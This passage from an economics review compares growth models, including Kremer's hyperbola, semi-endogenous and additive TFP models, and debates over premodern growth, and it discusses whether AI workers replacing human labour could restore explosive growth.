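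A larger population makes technology advance faster, so population must grow faster to keep income per person from rising. Population grows faster only if people are slightly richer, so income rises slowly as population grows. But population growth peaks when income per person reaches y*. Once technology advances too quickly for even that peak rate to hold income down, income rises past y* and population growth begins to fall.

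In Kremer's full-sample regression, each additional billion people goes with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth. If population can grow by at most 2.1% a year, the actual peak, growth falls below the regression's prediction once population passes roughly four billion. The world reached that number in the mid-1970s, only a few years after growth peaked. This rough calculation checks consistency but is not a forecast, because it takes the observed peak as given.

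Kremer did not calibrate the extended model and left a quantitative account of the transition to later research. He claimed only that the model matches recent history qualitatively, which it does for population. But the model also implies that the growth rate of technology keeps rising for some time after population growth starts to fall, so growth in income per person should rise too. With φ at 1, the growth rate of technology would have doubled between 1975 and 2025, because population doubled. Instead, growth in world income per person peaked in the 1960s, and growth at the frontier has not accelerated.

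The statistical evidence for a break was also mixed when Kremer wrote. He used a Chow test, which checks whether a regression's coefficients differ before and after a given date. He found little evidence of a break in 1970 when he weighted observations by the length of their intervals, but he did find one without the weights. He still argued that the recent slowdown differed in kind from earlier ones, because it came from rising income rather than war, epidemics or tyranny.

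### Jones's simulation

*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) derives the rise and fall of population growth from family decisions. People divide their time between working and raising children. At very low incomes, a higher wage makes it easier to pay for subsistence and leaves more for children. At higher incomes, a higher wage mainly increases the earnings lost to time spent with children, so families have fewer children. Death rates fall as people get richer.

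Jones chose three parameters of these preferences to match population growth at six levels of income. Two of these observations are world averages for the 1960s and 1980s, and another is for 1875–1900. The other three are rough guesses, including zero growth at incomes of both $250 and $50,000 per person in 1990 dollars. Jones therefore fitted the preferences partly to the start of the slowdown they are supposed to explain.

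Jones then added shocks to make the model match Kremer's population series exactly from 25,000 BCE onward. Some shocks temporarily lower productivity, and others change the share of output that goes to inventors, which depends on institutions such as patents and property rights. That share rises from 0.4% in the nineteenth century to an assumed 5% in the twentieth. Without this jump, the simulated Industrial Revolution comes more than 300 years later.

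The model has so many adjustable shocks that its exact match to past population is not evidence for it. The dates of the peaks are a better test because Jones did not choose them directly.

| | Simulation | Actual or projected |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in population growth | 2025 | 1968 |
| Peak in growth of income per person | about 2125 | 1960s |
| Income per person (1990 dollars) | 3,116 in 2000 | 5,145 in 1992 |
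| World population in 2100 | 25.8 billion | 10.2 billion (UN) |

The simulation puts events in the right order, but its population peak comes more than 50 years late and its income peak about 160 years late. Low simulated income probably explains part of the delay. The fitted population growth rate is close to its maximum at incomes of about $3,000 to $4,500, and the simulated economy reaches that range only around 2000. Projections beyond 2000 are very sensitive to φ. Jones set φ at 0.5, but at 0 the simulated population passes 250 billion before levelling off.

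### Galor and Weil: fewer, better-educated children

In Galor and Weil's model, fertility responds to the pace of technical change rather than to the level of income. Children can learn what they need by watching their parents until techniques start to change quickly, which makes that knowledge out of date and schooling more valuable. A growing population gradually speeds up technical change until parents begin to invest in education, and educated children then speed it up further.

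Faster technical change also makes families richer. At first they use some of the extra income to have more children, so population growth rises. Once they are well above subsistence, the shift towards education dominates and population growth falls.

The original paper contains no calibration. Lagerlöf (2005), in *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, supplied specific equations and parameter values, chosen to agree with related models and data. In this version, adults well above subsistence spend a fixed share γ of their time on children. Each child takes a basic amount of time τ plus schooling time e, so the number of surviving children per adult is

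n = γ/(τ + e)

If γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.15, for example, an adult has two children when there is no schooling. If schooling takes another 0.15, the adult has one child, which keeps the population constant because each child in the model has only one parent.

Lagerlöf's simulation reproduces the broad history of western Europe. After long stagnation, population and technology accelerate together. Population growth then falls while technology advances at a steady rate. That steady rate results partly from an assumption that a larger population speeds up technology only until it reaches a certain size. The simulation therefore doesn't show that lower fertility alone would have stopped the acceleration.

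Neither version can be tested against world growth since 1950. Galor and Weil do not firmly predict whether modern population growth will be positive, zero or negative. They also say their model does not fully apply to countries developing today, which can import technology and medicine. Those countries account for most of the world's population growth since 1950.

Economists still disagree about what triggered the demographic transition, and *Fertility and Growth* (Galor 2012) compares several proposed causes. Fertility peaked at nearly the same time in England and Germany, although Germany was much poorer, which fits poorly with a single income threshold. But the transition's effect on economic growth depends less on its trigger than on whether higher output still leads to more people.

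### When does a broken link stop acceleration?

Davidson argues that if population responds to output, growth accelerates even if ideas get harder to find quite quickly. Without that response, the remaining feedback is usually too weak to make growth accelerate.

His conditions use both φ, for models where people are the input to research, and φ_A, for models where output is the input. The pessimistic estimates are about −2 and −3.

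The output-based version starts from the production function

Y = A·K^α·L^β·W^(1−α−β)

where K is capital, L is labour and W is a fixed supply of land. Suppose output has been growing at a steady rate g, and a fixed share of it pays for research. Technology then grows at g/(1−φ_A). If capital and labour also grow in line with output, together they add (α+β)·g to output growth. The inputs therefore produce output growth of

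g × [α + β + 1/(1−φ_A)]

If the expression in brackets is greater than 1, output grows faster than the rate g assumed at the start of the calculation, so growth accelerates. This is Davidson's condition, slightly rearranged. If population doesn't depend on output, labour is no longer part of the feedback and the expression becomes α + 1/(1−φ_A).

The table uses Davidson's exponents, which are 0.9 for capital and labour combined and 0.4 for capital alone. Growth accelerates when the total is above 1.

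| φ_A | Technology, 1/(1−φ_A) | Total if population responds to output | Total if population is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.15 | 1.65 |
| −0.67 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| −1.3 | 0.43 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| −3 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| −9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At the pessimistic value of −3, the total is 1.15 when population responds to output, so growth accelerates. When population is independent, the total falls to 0.65. Growth then settles at a steady rate if population itself grows steadily. With population growth of n, that rate is

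g = β·n/(1 − α − 1/(1−φ_A))

If β is 0.5 and population grows by 1% a year, output grows by only 1.4% a year when φ_A is −3. When φ_A is −1.3, output grows by 3.0% and output per person by about 2%, which is close to actual growth at the frontier. Halving population growth would halve output growth in either case.

When people are the only input to research, as in Kremer's model, breaking the link between output and population stops the acceleration for any φ below 1. If population still responds to output and land's share is below about a third, growth accelerates even with φ at −2, so harder research alone does not stop it. Davidson concludes that the demographic transition, rather than increasingly difficult research, ended the acceleration.

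The output-based version supports that conclusion less strongly. Roodman's preferred fit implies a φ_A of 0.2, which gives a total of 1.65 even when population is independent. Growth should therefore have continued to accelerate after fertility fell. Davidson reports that applying the same method to data from 1000 CE onward gives a φ_A of −1.3, which is low enough for the acceleration to stop. He suggests that the higher estimate may include one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research and business innovation.

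This is plausible. In Jones's simulation, the yearly number of new ideas rises about 110,000-fold between the earliest period and the twentieth century. Larger populations contribute a factor of 108 and better rewards for inventors a factor of 245. In a model that uses only the size of the economy, both would appear as effects of size.

But a forecaster cannot consistently use both the demographic explanation for the recent miss and Roodman's median explosion date of 2047. The explanation requires φ_A to be below −0.67, while the date comes from a fit with φ_A at 0.2.

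### Does the timing match?

The timing in the leading countries fits the fertility explanation fairly well. Fertility there began to fall in the 1870s and 1880s. Output per person in western Europe and the United States grew faster after 1900 than in the nineteenth century, but its growth rate did not keep rising. A lag of a few decades makes sense because children need time to become workers and inventors.

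American history fits this explanation less well. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed steady. If steady income growth depends on a growing population, it should have slowed too. Davidson replies that other changes made up for slower population growth. He cites an estimate that the rising share of people in research accounts for 58% of growth since 1950 and better education for another 20%. More countries also joined the technological frontier, so American population growth is a poor measure of growth in the number of people looking for new ideas.

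Falling fertility did not cause most of the slowdown in GWP growth after the 1960s, although population and GWP both grew fastest in that decade. The dates are too close together for lower fertility to have caused a shortage of inventors in the 1970s, since a child not born in 1970 would have spent most of the next two decades growing up. The direct effect on population was also small. Between the 1960s and the 1970s, population growth slowed by about 0.1 percentage points, whereas growth in income per person slowed by 1.1 points.

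Over a longer period, slower population growth accounts for more of the decline in GWP growth. Between the 1960s and 2000–19, annual population growth fell by 0.8 percentage points and annual growth in income per person fell by 0.5, so population accounts for more than half of the decline.

The explosive models went wrong mainly because growth failed to rise, rather than because it fell. Kremer's regression implies that a world of 7.8 billion people, the population in 2019, would grow by about 4% a year. The actual rate was about 1.1%, three points lower. Roodman's preferred curve implies GWP growth of 6.5% for the same year, also about three points above the average for the 2010s. The missing population growth could therefore account for the missing output growth if each additional person had added an average amount of output. In practice the effect would have been smaller, because children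 don't work and new workers need land and equipment. The close match is also partly luck, since the two figures come from separate models.

### A prediction or a repair?

The fertility explanation has a basis outside the explosive models, since European fertility had been falling for decades before 1960 and demographers emphasised fertility in their dispute over the hyperbolic equation. But Kremer added falling fertility to a growth model of this kind only after world population growth had been slowing for two decades, and Jones then used data from the slowdown to calibrate his simulation. Their results show that the explanation is consistent with the slowdown, but they didn't forecast it.

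Falling fertility can also become a circular explanation for the population misses, since population growth slows when people have fewer children and death rates don't fall enough to compensate. To avoid this, the explanation must specify in advance when fertility will fall, for example at a certain level of income or pace of technical change. Falling fertility is a more informative explanation for the output misses, because it uses one series to explain another.

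Popular discussions of this explanation often include a chart of how long the world economy took to double, plotted on logarithmic scales against the number of years before 2020. Doubling times fall along an almost straight line for thousands of years, then stop falling around 1960. Proponents argue that technology and output stopped accelerating because population did.

Critics reply that the choice of 2020 exaggerates the bend. On a logarithmic scale, the distance between 1960 and 2000 depends on the ratio of the years remaining until 2020, which is 60 to 20, or 3 to 1. Counting down to 2100 instead makes the ratio 140 to 100, or 1.4 to 1. The recent points then bunch together, and a straight line can pass close to them. Critics also complain that the chart omits several periods, including some in which output fell.

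These criticisms of the chart are fair, but plotting doubling times against the size of the economy removes the arbitrary date and still shows the slowdown. A more serious problem is that the chart can't show whether falling fertility caused it. The chart would look much the same if the easier discoveries had run out around 1960.

It could help to run a holdout test, in which researchers estimate how fertility responded to income and technical change in western Europe before 1950, then use the result to predict population growth in the rest of the world since 1950. None of the three models has been tested this way. Comparing countries is less useful for testing predictions of output, because ideas cross borders.

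The coming decades may provide better evidence on the demographic explanation. If growth at the frontier depends on a growing number of researchers, it should slow as population growth declines and the share of people in research stops rising. If frontier growth instead sped up without either more researchers or machines that do their work, that would count against the explanation. A slowdown would support it only weakly, since growth could also slow because research is getting harder.

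### What if output could produce workers again?

The demographic explanation leads to a conditional forecast. Davidson asks what would happen if AI systems could do every task that human workers do, at a lower cost. Total labour would then be the number of human workers plus the number of AI workers. Firms could build more AI workers by investing output, just as they build machines today:

dR/dt = s·Y − δ·R

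Here R is the stock of AI workers, s is the share of output that firms invest in them, and δ is the rate at which they wear out or become obsolete. More output would again lead to more labour, which would restore the old feedback.

In the earlier table, this moves the economy from the last column to the second-to-last. At φ_A = −3, the total rises from 0.65 to 1.15 and growth accelerates again. Davidson therefore advises against trusting long-run explosive models by default, but thinks they become relevant again if AI can replace human workers.

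AI workers could also avoid the limit on human population growth. In Kremer's extended model, this limit means that technology eventually grows faster than population. A child takes about two decades to become a worker, but a factory could produce AI workers as fast as its equipment and materials allowed. The restored feedback could therefore be much faster than the original.

Partial automation might not be enough to accelerate growth. In one model where both production and research use capital and labour, Davidson finds that capital's share of income would have to rise from about 40% to more than 75% in both activities before growth accelerated, assuming the pessimistic φ of −2. In other models, growth depends on whether capital can substitute for labour easily enough, or on how quickly firms automate the remaining tasks. A few essential tasks that only people can do could eventually limit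 growth across the whole economy.

Davidson shows that many standard models of modern growth also imply much faster growth if capital can replace labour, so the forecast does not rest entirely on the demographic account of history. He cites one by Hanson in which full automation raises annual growth from 4.3% to 45%. Regulation, scarce materials and slow physical experiments could still prevent such rates. Davidson gives explosive growth a probability of more than one in three even if AI can replace human workers.

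The explosion dates from the historical fits would not apply to an economy of AI workers, because those dates depend on how quickly people turned higher output into larger populations and new ideas. The timing would instead depend on when AI workers became available, what they cost to build and how quickly they could improve technology.

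## Which growth models fit the decades since 1950 better?

Economists have built several growth models to match modern data, and these fit the decades since 1950 much better than the explosive models do. In most of them, growth is steady or gradually slows, and a larger economy doesn't grow at a higher rate. But most don't explain the long acceleration before 1900. They also usually describe the United States rather than the world, and many focus on total factor productivity (TFP), the output per unit of combined labour and capital, which economists use as a measure of technology.

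### Five times the researchers, the same growth

Around 1990, Paul Romer and other economists proposed models in which companies pay researchers to find new ideas. Most of these models came down to one equation:

growth rate of A = δ·L_A

Here A is technology, L_A is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. This is Kremer's first idea equation with researchers in place of the whole population, so φ = 1. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, so growth accelerates if the number of researchers keeps rising. Romer and the others assumed a constant population, which kept growth steady.

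Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, checked this against postwar data. He first showed that American growth had been steady. If an economist in 1929 had fitted a constant growth rate to US output per person since 1880 and extended it to 1987, the forecast would have been only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% after.

If a permanent change in a variable permanently changes the growth rate, and the growth rate has no trend, then the variable should have no trend either, unless something else cancels it out. The number of researchers fails this test badly. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan went from about 120,000 in 1965 to more than 400,000 in 1987. According to the equation, American TFP growth should have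 risen about fivefold, but it had no clear trend, and TFP growth in France and Japan fell.

Research effort rose in all four countries that Jones examined, and adding them together doesn't change the result. The combined test matters because ideas cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit. The growth data are noisy, but not enough to make them consistent with the equation. Jones's 95% confidence interval for the trend in US growth runs from −0.25 to +0.28 percentage points per decade. Even at the top of that range, growth would have risen by only about one point between 1950 and 1987.

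Jones also tested models in which the share of output a country invests determines its growth rate. He found that a permanent rise in investment speeds up growth for eight to ten years at most.

These results also count against Kremer's first version, but not against explosive models with a lower φ.

### Growth that depends on population growth

Jones proposed a repair in a companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). It uses the equation with φ from the first section and sets φ below 1:

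dA/dt = δ·L_A·A^φ

Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = δ·L_A / A^(1−φ)

Growth is steady only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow at the same rate. If researchers are a fixed share of a population growing at rate n, the top grows at n. If technology grows at rate g, the bottom grows at (1−φ)·g. Setting the two equal gives the steady growth rate:

g = n/(1−φ)

If the population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year when φ is 0.5, by 1% when φ is 0 and by 0.33% when φ is −2. The model is semi-endogenous because growth comes from research within the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

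The number of researchers now affects the level of technology, and technology can keep growing only if the number of researchers does. This removes the conflict with the postwar data. The number of American researchers grew by roughly 4% a year between 1950 and the late 1980s, which is compatible with steady technological growth of 2% a year if φ is −1.

Moving more people into research still raises growth, but only for a time that depends heavily on φ. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) considers an economy growing at 2% whose steady rate is 1%. Half of the gap closes in 14 years if φ is −2, but takes about 200 years if φ is 0.8. In the slower case, a temporary boost could easily be mistaken for a permanent one.

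### Measuring how fast research gets harder

Estimating φ requires comparing growth with the research effort behind it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) did this for the whole US economy and several narrower fields. They divided American spending on R&D and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. They then defined research productivity as TFP growth per researcher.

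Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. Most of the fall comes from rising effort, since TFP growth fell by less than half. If research productivity keeps falling at that pace, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

In the semi-endogenous model, research productivity falls by (1−φ)% for every 1% rise in technology. The values of φ in the table come from applying this relation to the study's results.

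| Field | Change in research productivity (% a year) | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3 | −2.4 |
| Computer chip density, 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.8 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2 to −9.9 | −3.5 to −6.2 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | −3.4 to +1.3 | −1.5 to 1.9 |
| Sales of listed firms, three decades | −11.1 | −0.1 |

Chips have a high φ even though research productivity fell quickly, because the fall was small relative to the rise in density of about 35% a year. In the published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) reach the same overall conclusion, and in his 2022 review Jones rounds φ for the whole economy to −2.

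Part of the decline comes from measuring progress in percentages. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepted that ideas are getting harder to find on this measure but asked why it should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Because TFP roughly tripled over the period, the decline is smaller in absolute terms, but the gain per researcher still fell about 14-fold.

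Newer studies of individual firms challenge the explanation more directly. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, report that American firms now get more patents from a given amount of R&D. Firms whose patents grow faster also have faster productivity growth, and this relationship has been fairly steady for four decades. The part of firms' growth that patents don't account for has declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the effect of R&D on productivity in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It concludes that the results of R&D must also become obsolete faster, and finds signs of growing technological rivalry between firms.

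Patents vary in how much useful knowledge they contain, so more patents per dollar don't prove that discovery has become easier. Still, these findings make it risky to read φ as a direct measure of how many discoveries remain. The gap between research effort and growth is well established, but if firms increasingly spend money on replacing one another's products, the aggregate φ will also include that effect.

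### Where American growth came from

If φ is about −2 and population grows by 1% a year, technology should grow by only about 0.3% a year in the long run. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. Jones attributes most of the difference to changes that can't go on forever. He first did this kind of accounting in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) and updated it in his 2022 review.

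| Source of growth since the 1950s | Contribution (percentage points a year) | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | Time that people can spend in school |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 | Ends when no misallocation remains |
| More of the population in research | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
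| Population growth | 0.3 | Lasts as long as population grows |

Population growth accounts for about a sixth of the total, which Jones rounds to 20%. Some other sources are already fading. Average schooling rose by almost a year per decade in the twentieth century, but high school and college graduation rates have levelled off since the 1990s.

Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The estimate of 0.3 points for better use of talent is based mainly on research on falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, and he stresses how uncertain it is. The split between population growth and the rising research share depends on assuming that each 1% increase in researchers eventually raises technology by a third of a percent. If the true figure were two-thirds of a percent, population growth would contribute about 0.7 points and the rising research share about 0.3.

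In 1995, Jones argued against other models that it would take an "astonishing coincidence" for large changes in the causes of growth to cancel out and leave growth steady. His own accounting also faces this problem, because several temporary sources of growth have to add up to nearly the same total decade after decade. Slow adjustment smooths out some of the variation, but with φ at −2, half of any adjustment happens within a decade or two.

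### Does growth need more researchers or a steady share?

Other economists responded to Jones's tests differently. *Growth Without Scale Effects* helped introduce product-variety models, in which a larger economy also has more kinds of products to improve. If the economy doubles in size, twice as many researchers work on twice as many products, so each product improves no faster than before. Steady growth in these models requires a steady share of people or output in research, but it doesn't require the number of researchers to keep growing.

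Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, compared the product-variety account with the semi-endogenous one. By 2000, the number of research workers in five leading economies was growing less than a third as fast as in the early 1950s, yet US TFP growth had not declined significantly. R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of US output from 1957 to 2000. Both facts favour the product-variety account.

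They also ran holdout tests, fitting each model to data from 1953 up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and using it to forecast TFP up to 2000, given the actual amount of research. Across twelve versions, the average error was 8.5% for the semi-endogenous model and 4.4% for the product-variety model. The semi-endogenous model kept forecasting a slowdown in productivity growth while growth was speeding up.

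Ha and Howitt's data end in 2000, near the height of the computer boom. By Jones's figures, TFP growth in American business then halved, from 2.2% a year in 2000–07 to 1.1% in 2007–13. The later period includes a deep recession, but the semi-endogenous forecast of slower growth looks less mistaken than it did in 2006. The results on trends also depend on what counts as research. When Ha and Howitt left out defence and space research, the growth of research workers no longer had a significant downward trend, and research spending rose as a share of output, but the semi-endogenous model still forecast worse.

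### Growth by equal amounts

Thomas Philippon questions the assumption that TFP grows by a percentage at all. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, proposes that it rises by the same absolute amount each year:

A(t+τ) = A(t) + b·τ

If US TFP in 1947 is set to 1, b is about 0.0245, so TFP rises each year by about 2.45% of its 1947 level. The growth rate therefore started at about 2.45%. It fell to about 1.2% by the late 1980s, when TFP had doubled, and to 0.9% by 2019.

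Philippon's main test fits an additive model (a straight line) and an exponential model to TFP for 1947–83, then uses each to forecast 1984–2019. Both fit the first period about equally well. By 2019, the straight line reaches about 2.76, while an exponential curve with the same values in 1947 and 1983 reaches 3.54, or 28% more. Actual TFP stayed near the straight line, so economists have a productivity slowdown to explain only if they assume exponential growth.

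In Philippon's additive model, output per hour rises by larger and larger amounts even as its percentage growth falls, because better technology makes it profitable to use more machinery. His forecast of output per hour is much closer to the actual figures than an exponential forecast. But the model misses shorter swings. It implies that output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 1995 and 2007, roughly half the actual rate in American business.

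The additive model also did better when Philippon replaced the single 1983 cut-off with repeated forecasts for 1890–2019, updating the trend as new data arrived. Over ten-year horizons, the exponential model's errors for the United States were about 25% larger than the additive model's, and over twenty years they were 44% larger. The additive model forecast better in each of 23 countries.

A follow-up study, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), further supports the additive model. Its first author is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones. The study starts with odds strongly in favour of exponential growth and updates them with each year's forecast errors. The data before 1960 do little to distinguish the two models, but by 2022 the probability of the additive model is close to 1.

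That probability assumes that one of the two models is exactly right. Callum Jones and colleagues doubt that, and say they could reject the strong upward bend of an exponential but not a curve that bends upward only slightly. A hyperbola bends upward even more than an exponential, so the postwar TFP data are evidence against it too, though the study did not test one.

The choice of TFP series also matters. Philippon's increments stay constant when TFP includes gains from better-educated workers, but shrink in later years when he uses a series that removes those gains. Ha and Howitt's series for 1950–2000 shows no significant fall in the TFP growth rate, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the fall that the additive model implies.

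The additive model would also have failed an earlier holdout test. An exponential trend extended from 1929 to 1987 would have given a forecast 5% too high. Assuming additive TFP growth instead, with output per person responding as in Philippon's model, would have made the forecast roughly 30% too low. Philippon explains this with a break around 1930, when electricity came into widespread use and the yearly increments grew. In the follow-up study, the increment more than triples between the 1920s and 1950, which a forecaster in 1929 could not have known.

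Callum Jones and colleagues take their result as evidence that φ is close to zero. This reading holds only if research effort is roughly constant. If effort grew by 4.3% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, equal yearly increments imply a φ of about −3. The two studies disagree more about whether anyone can measure research effort than about productivity. Callum Jones and colleagues argue that formal R&D captures only a fraction of innovation.

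### Steady growth needs an exact value

With a constant number of researchers, technology grows exponentially only if φ is exactly 1, and nothing in the theory explains why research would have that value. Suppose technology is growing 2% a year today. If φ is 1.1, technology reaches infinity in 500 years. If φ is 0.9, its growth rate falls to 1% over the same period and keeps falling.

The product-variety models require φ to equal exactly 1 and the number of products to grow exactly in proportion to population. Charles Jones called this a "double knife-edge". Ha and Howitt replied with estimates that did not impose either condition and found no support for the semi-endogenous alternative, though many of the estimates were imprecise.

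Semi-endogenous models work with any φ below 1, but they need population to grow at a constant percentage rate. Jones argues that population growth is a historical fact, whatever its cause, and that living things reproduce in proportion to their numbers, as bacteria do when they divide. The second argument is a good reason to write births as a rate per person, but it doesn't explain why that rate should stay constant, and among people it has not. If population stops growing, the steady growth rate in these models is zero.

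Improvements in the quality of researchers could in principle substitute for growth in their number. But for quality to grow steadily, a parameter would also have to take an exact value. A child whose parents had twice as much human capital would have to learn twice as much from each hour of school. Jones finds essentially no evidence for this.

Explosive models avoid the problem because they work with any B above 0. This theoretical advantage matters little for describing a few decades. In the example above, growth after 70 years would be 2.3% with φ at 1.1 and 1.8% with φ at 0.9, and both could pass for steady growth in noisy data. An exponential can therefore describe the period since 1950 well even if it doesn't hold forever.

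### The models side by side

The studies use different data series, so the table gives only a rough comparison. The number of constants does not include the research data that some models also need. The percentages are typical errors in Ha and Howitt's study for US TFP between 1953 and 2000.

| Model | Constants to fit | Fit since 1950 | Fit before 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's hyperbola (GWP) | 4 | Implies 6.5% growth in 2019; average for 2010–19 was 3.6% | Matches the long acceleration, with large misses |
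| Exponential trend | 2 | 4.7%; too high for TFP after 1983 | Fails when extended back |
| Semi-endogenous | 4 | 4.4%; forecast too little growth in the 1990s | Accelerates if population growth or the research share rises |
| Product-variety | 3 | 4.5%; better forecasts up to 2000 | Accelerates only if the research share rises |
| Additive | 2, plus 2 for each break | Best forecasts of TFP after 1983 | Needs several breaks |

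Models that add research data and more constants fit the sample only slightly better than a plain exponential trend. American productivity has grown so smoothly since 1950 that almost any gently rising curve fits it, so forecasts are a better test of the models than fit. All four modern models have much smaller errors on recent growth than the hyperbola, but the comparison favors them because their constants were estimated from modern data alone.

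These models fit poorly when extended backwards. If American output per person had grown at 2% a year since 1500, the 1870 level of about $3,000 would imply a starting level of about $2. Philippon's postwar straight line does even worse, reaching zero TFP in 1906.

Semi-endogenous models can do better because they use the same idea equation as Kremer's model. Charles Jones's simulation of the Industrial Revolution produces both the acceleration and the later slowdown, though the slowdown comes decades too late. *The Postwar Growth Slowdown and the Path of Economic Development* (Huang 2017) adds education to a model of this type, using Galor and Weil's link between technical change and schooling. In the model, growth rises at first, then slows as population growth falls and schooling approaches its limit. But Huang built the model to explain a slowdown that had already happened, and kept the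 share of time spent on research constant although the actual share has risen.

Philippon instead fits earlier data by adding more breaks to the trend. In British output per person he finds one between 1650 and 1700, when growth first became positive, and another around 1830. Between breaks, output per person grows roughly linearly, so most of the long-run acceleration comes from the breaks themselves. He links the breaks to the spread of technologies that changed the whole economy, but the model doesn't predict when such a technology will arrive or how much it will raise the yearly increment.

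## Was earlier growth a smooth curve or a series of steps?

The evidence that growth followed a smooth curve before the Industrial Revolution is weak, and the available population figures look slightly more like a series of steps. But those figures are too rough to establish either view.

The answer affects how to interpret growth since 1950. If growth had followed a hyperbola for thousands of years, the recent steady growth is a break in the pattern and needs an explanation, such as falling fertility. If growth rates instead rose in a few distinct transitions, usually identified as the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, steady growth is normal between transitions, and growth since 1950 is a new level. That would explain why GWP growth stopped rising, but not why it fell from 5.0% a year in the 1960s to 3.6% in the 2010s.

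### Garfinkel's test of the premodern record

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) tests the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century (B = 1 in the hyperbolic equation). The alternative is a one-off rise in growth during the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

A regression on the whole record can't distinguish a smooth curve from a series of steps. B measures whether growth was faster when the world was larger, and a single large step also produces that pattern. In Garfinkel's example, an economy that stood still until 1700 and then grew by 2% a year would give a B significantly above zero, although its growth rate changed only once. The test therefore has to use data from before the step.

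Garfinkel fitted a power law to population data from 10,000 BCE onward, adding later dates one at a time. The estimate of B did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero (exponential growth) and excludes Kremer's value of 1. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, B was significantly above zero for most of the period. But that result came mainly from one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which covers the early spread of farming. Without it, B was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

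Simple averages show the same pattern. The table gives population growth in per cent a year.

| Period | Kremer's series | HYDE 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.004 | 0.029 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| 1–1700 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| 1700–1900 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Growth hardly changed between the second period and the third, even though the typical population was about eleven times as large in Kremer's series and almost six times as large in HYDE. With B at 0.5, growth should have more than tripled in Kremer's series and more than doubled in HYDE. After 1700, growth rose at least sixfold while the typical population only about tripled. With B at 0.5, growth should have risen by about 70%.

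Growth was slow in late antiquity and faster after 1000, which the averages don't show. The averages also depend on uncertain estimates. HYDE's error ranges for the years 1 and 1700 are consistent with average growth between those dates of anywhere from almost zero to 0.15% a year.

Garfinkel doesn't trust most of these figures either. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also accepted a commenter's point that genetic estimates are a poor substitute.

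Garfinkel had more confidence in archaeological series, which infer population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, in each period. Many of these series show a short burst of growth, often attributed to the start of intensive farming in the region, followed by a flat or falling population. Over the few thousand years around each burst, growth was about as fast as in common estimates for the years 1 to 1500. This is weak evidence against a hyperbola, which implies that growth was slower when the world's population was smaller. Garfinkel read these results from published graphs without analysing the data, and he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the series were useless for this purpose.

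Faster growth after 1500 could reflect either a hyperbola or a transition lasting several centuries. Garfinkel is fairly confident that the world grew much more between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but the shape of the rise is uncertain. Potatoes and maize from the Americas raised population in Europe and China, and their introduction could happen only once.

### The argument over B

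Roodman objected in a comment on the study that Garfinkel was mostly testing the wrong value. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date for any B above zero, and Roodman's estimate for GWP is 0.55. Rejecting B = 1 therefore shows that Kremer's version is wrong, but growth could still have been hyperbolic.

Garfinkel agreed that the criticism was valid. He added that, if the data were accurate, he would consider the hyperbola consistent with the record before 1700 as long as the estimate of B was not significantly below 0.5. The upper end of his own confidence interval is about 0.5. His regression is compatible with both exponential growth and a hyperbola with a B of 0.3 or 0.4, so it does not settle Roodman's question.

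Roodman's second objection was that a claim that growth "tended to be" proportional to size has no precise meaning without a model of how far growth can deviate from the trend. He still accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes. In his holdout tests, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was well above the central forecasts, which supports the view that growth came in steps.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the same discussion. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up at some point. But Christiano conceded that a bad estimate for the year 1 could remove most of the effect. If population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, much closer to the 40 or 50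 in the usual series.

The calculation also doesn't show when growth sped up. In the table, nearly all the acceleration before 1700 happened around 5000 BCE, which is when a step-change view would put the transition to farming.

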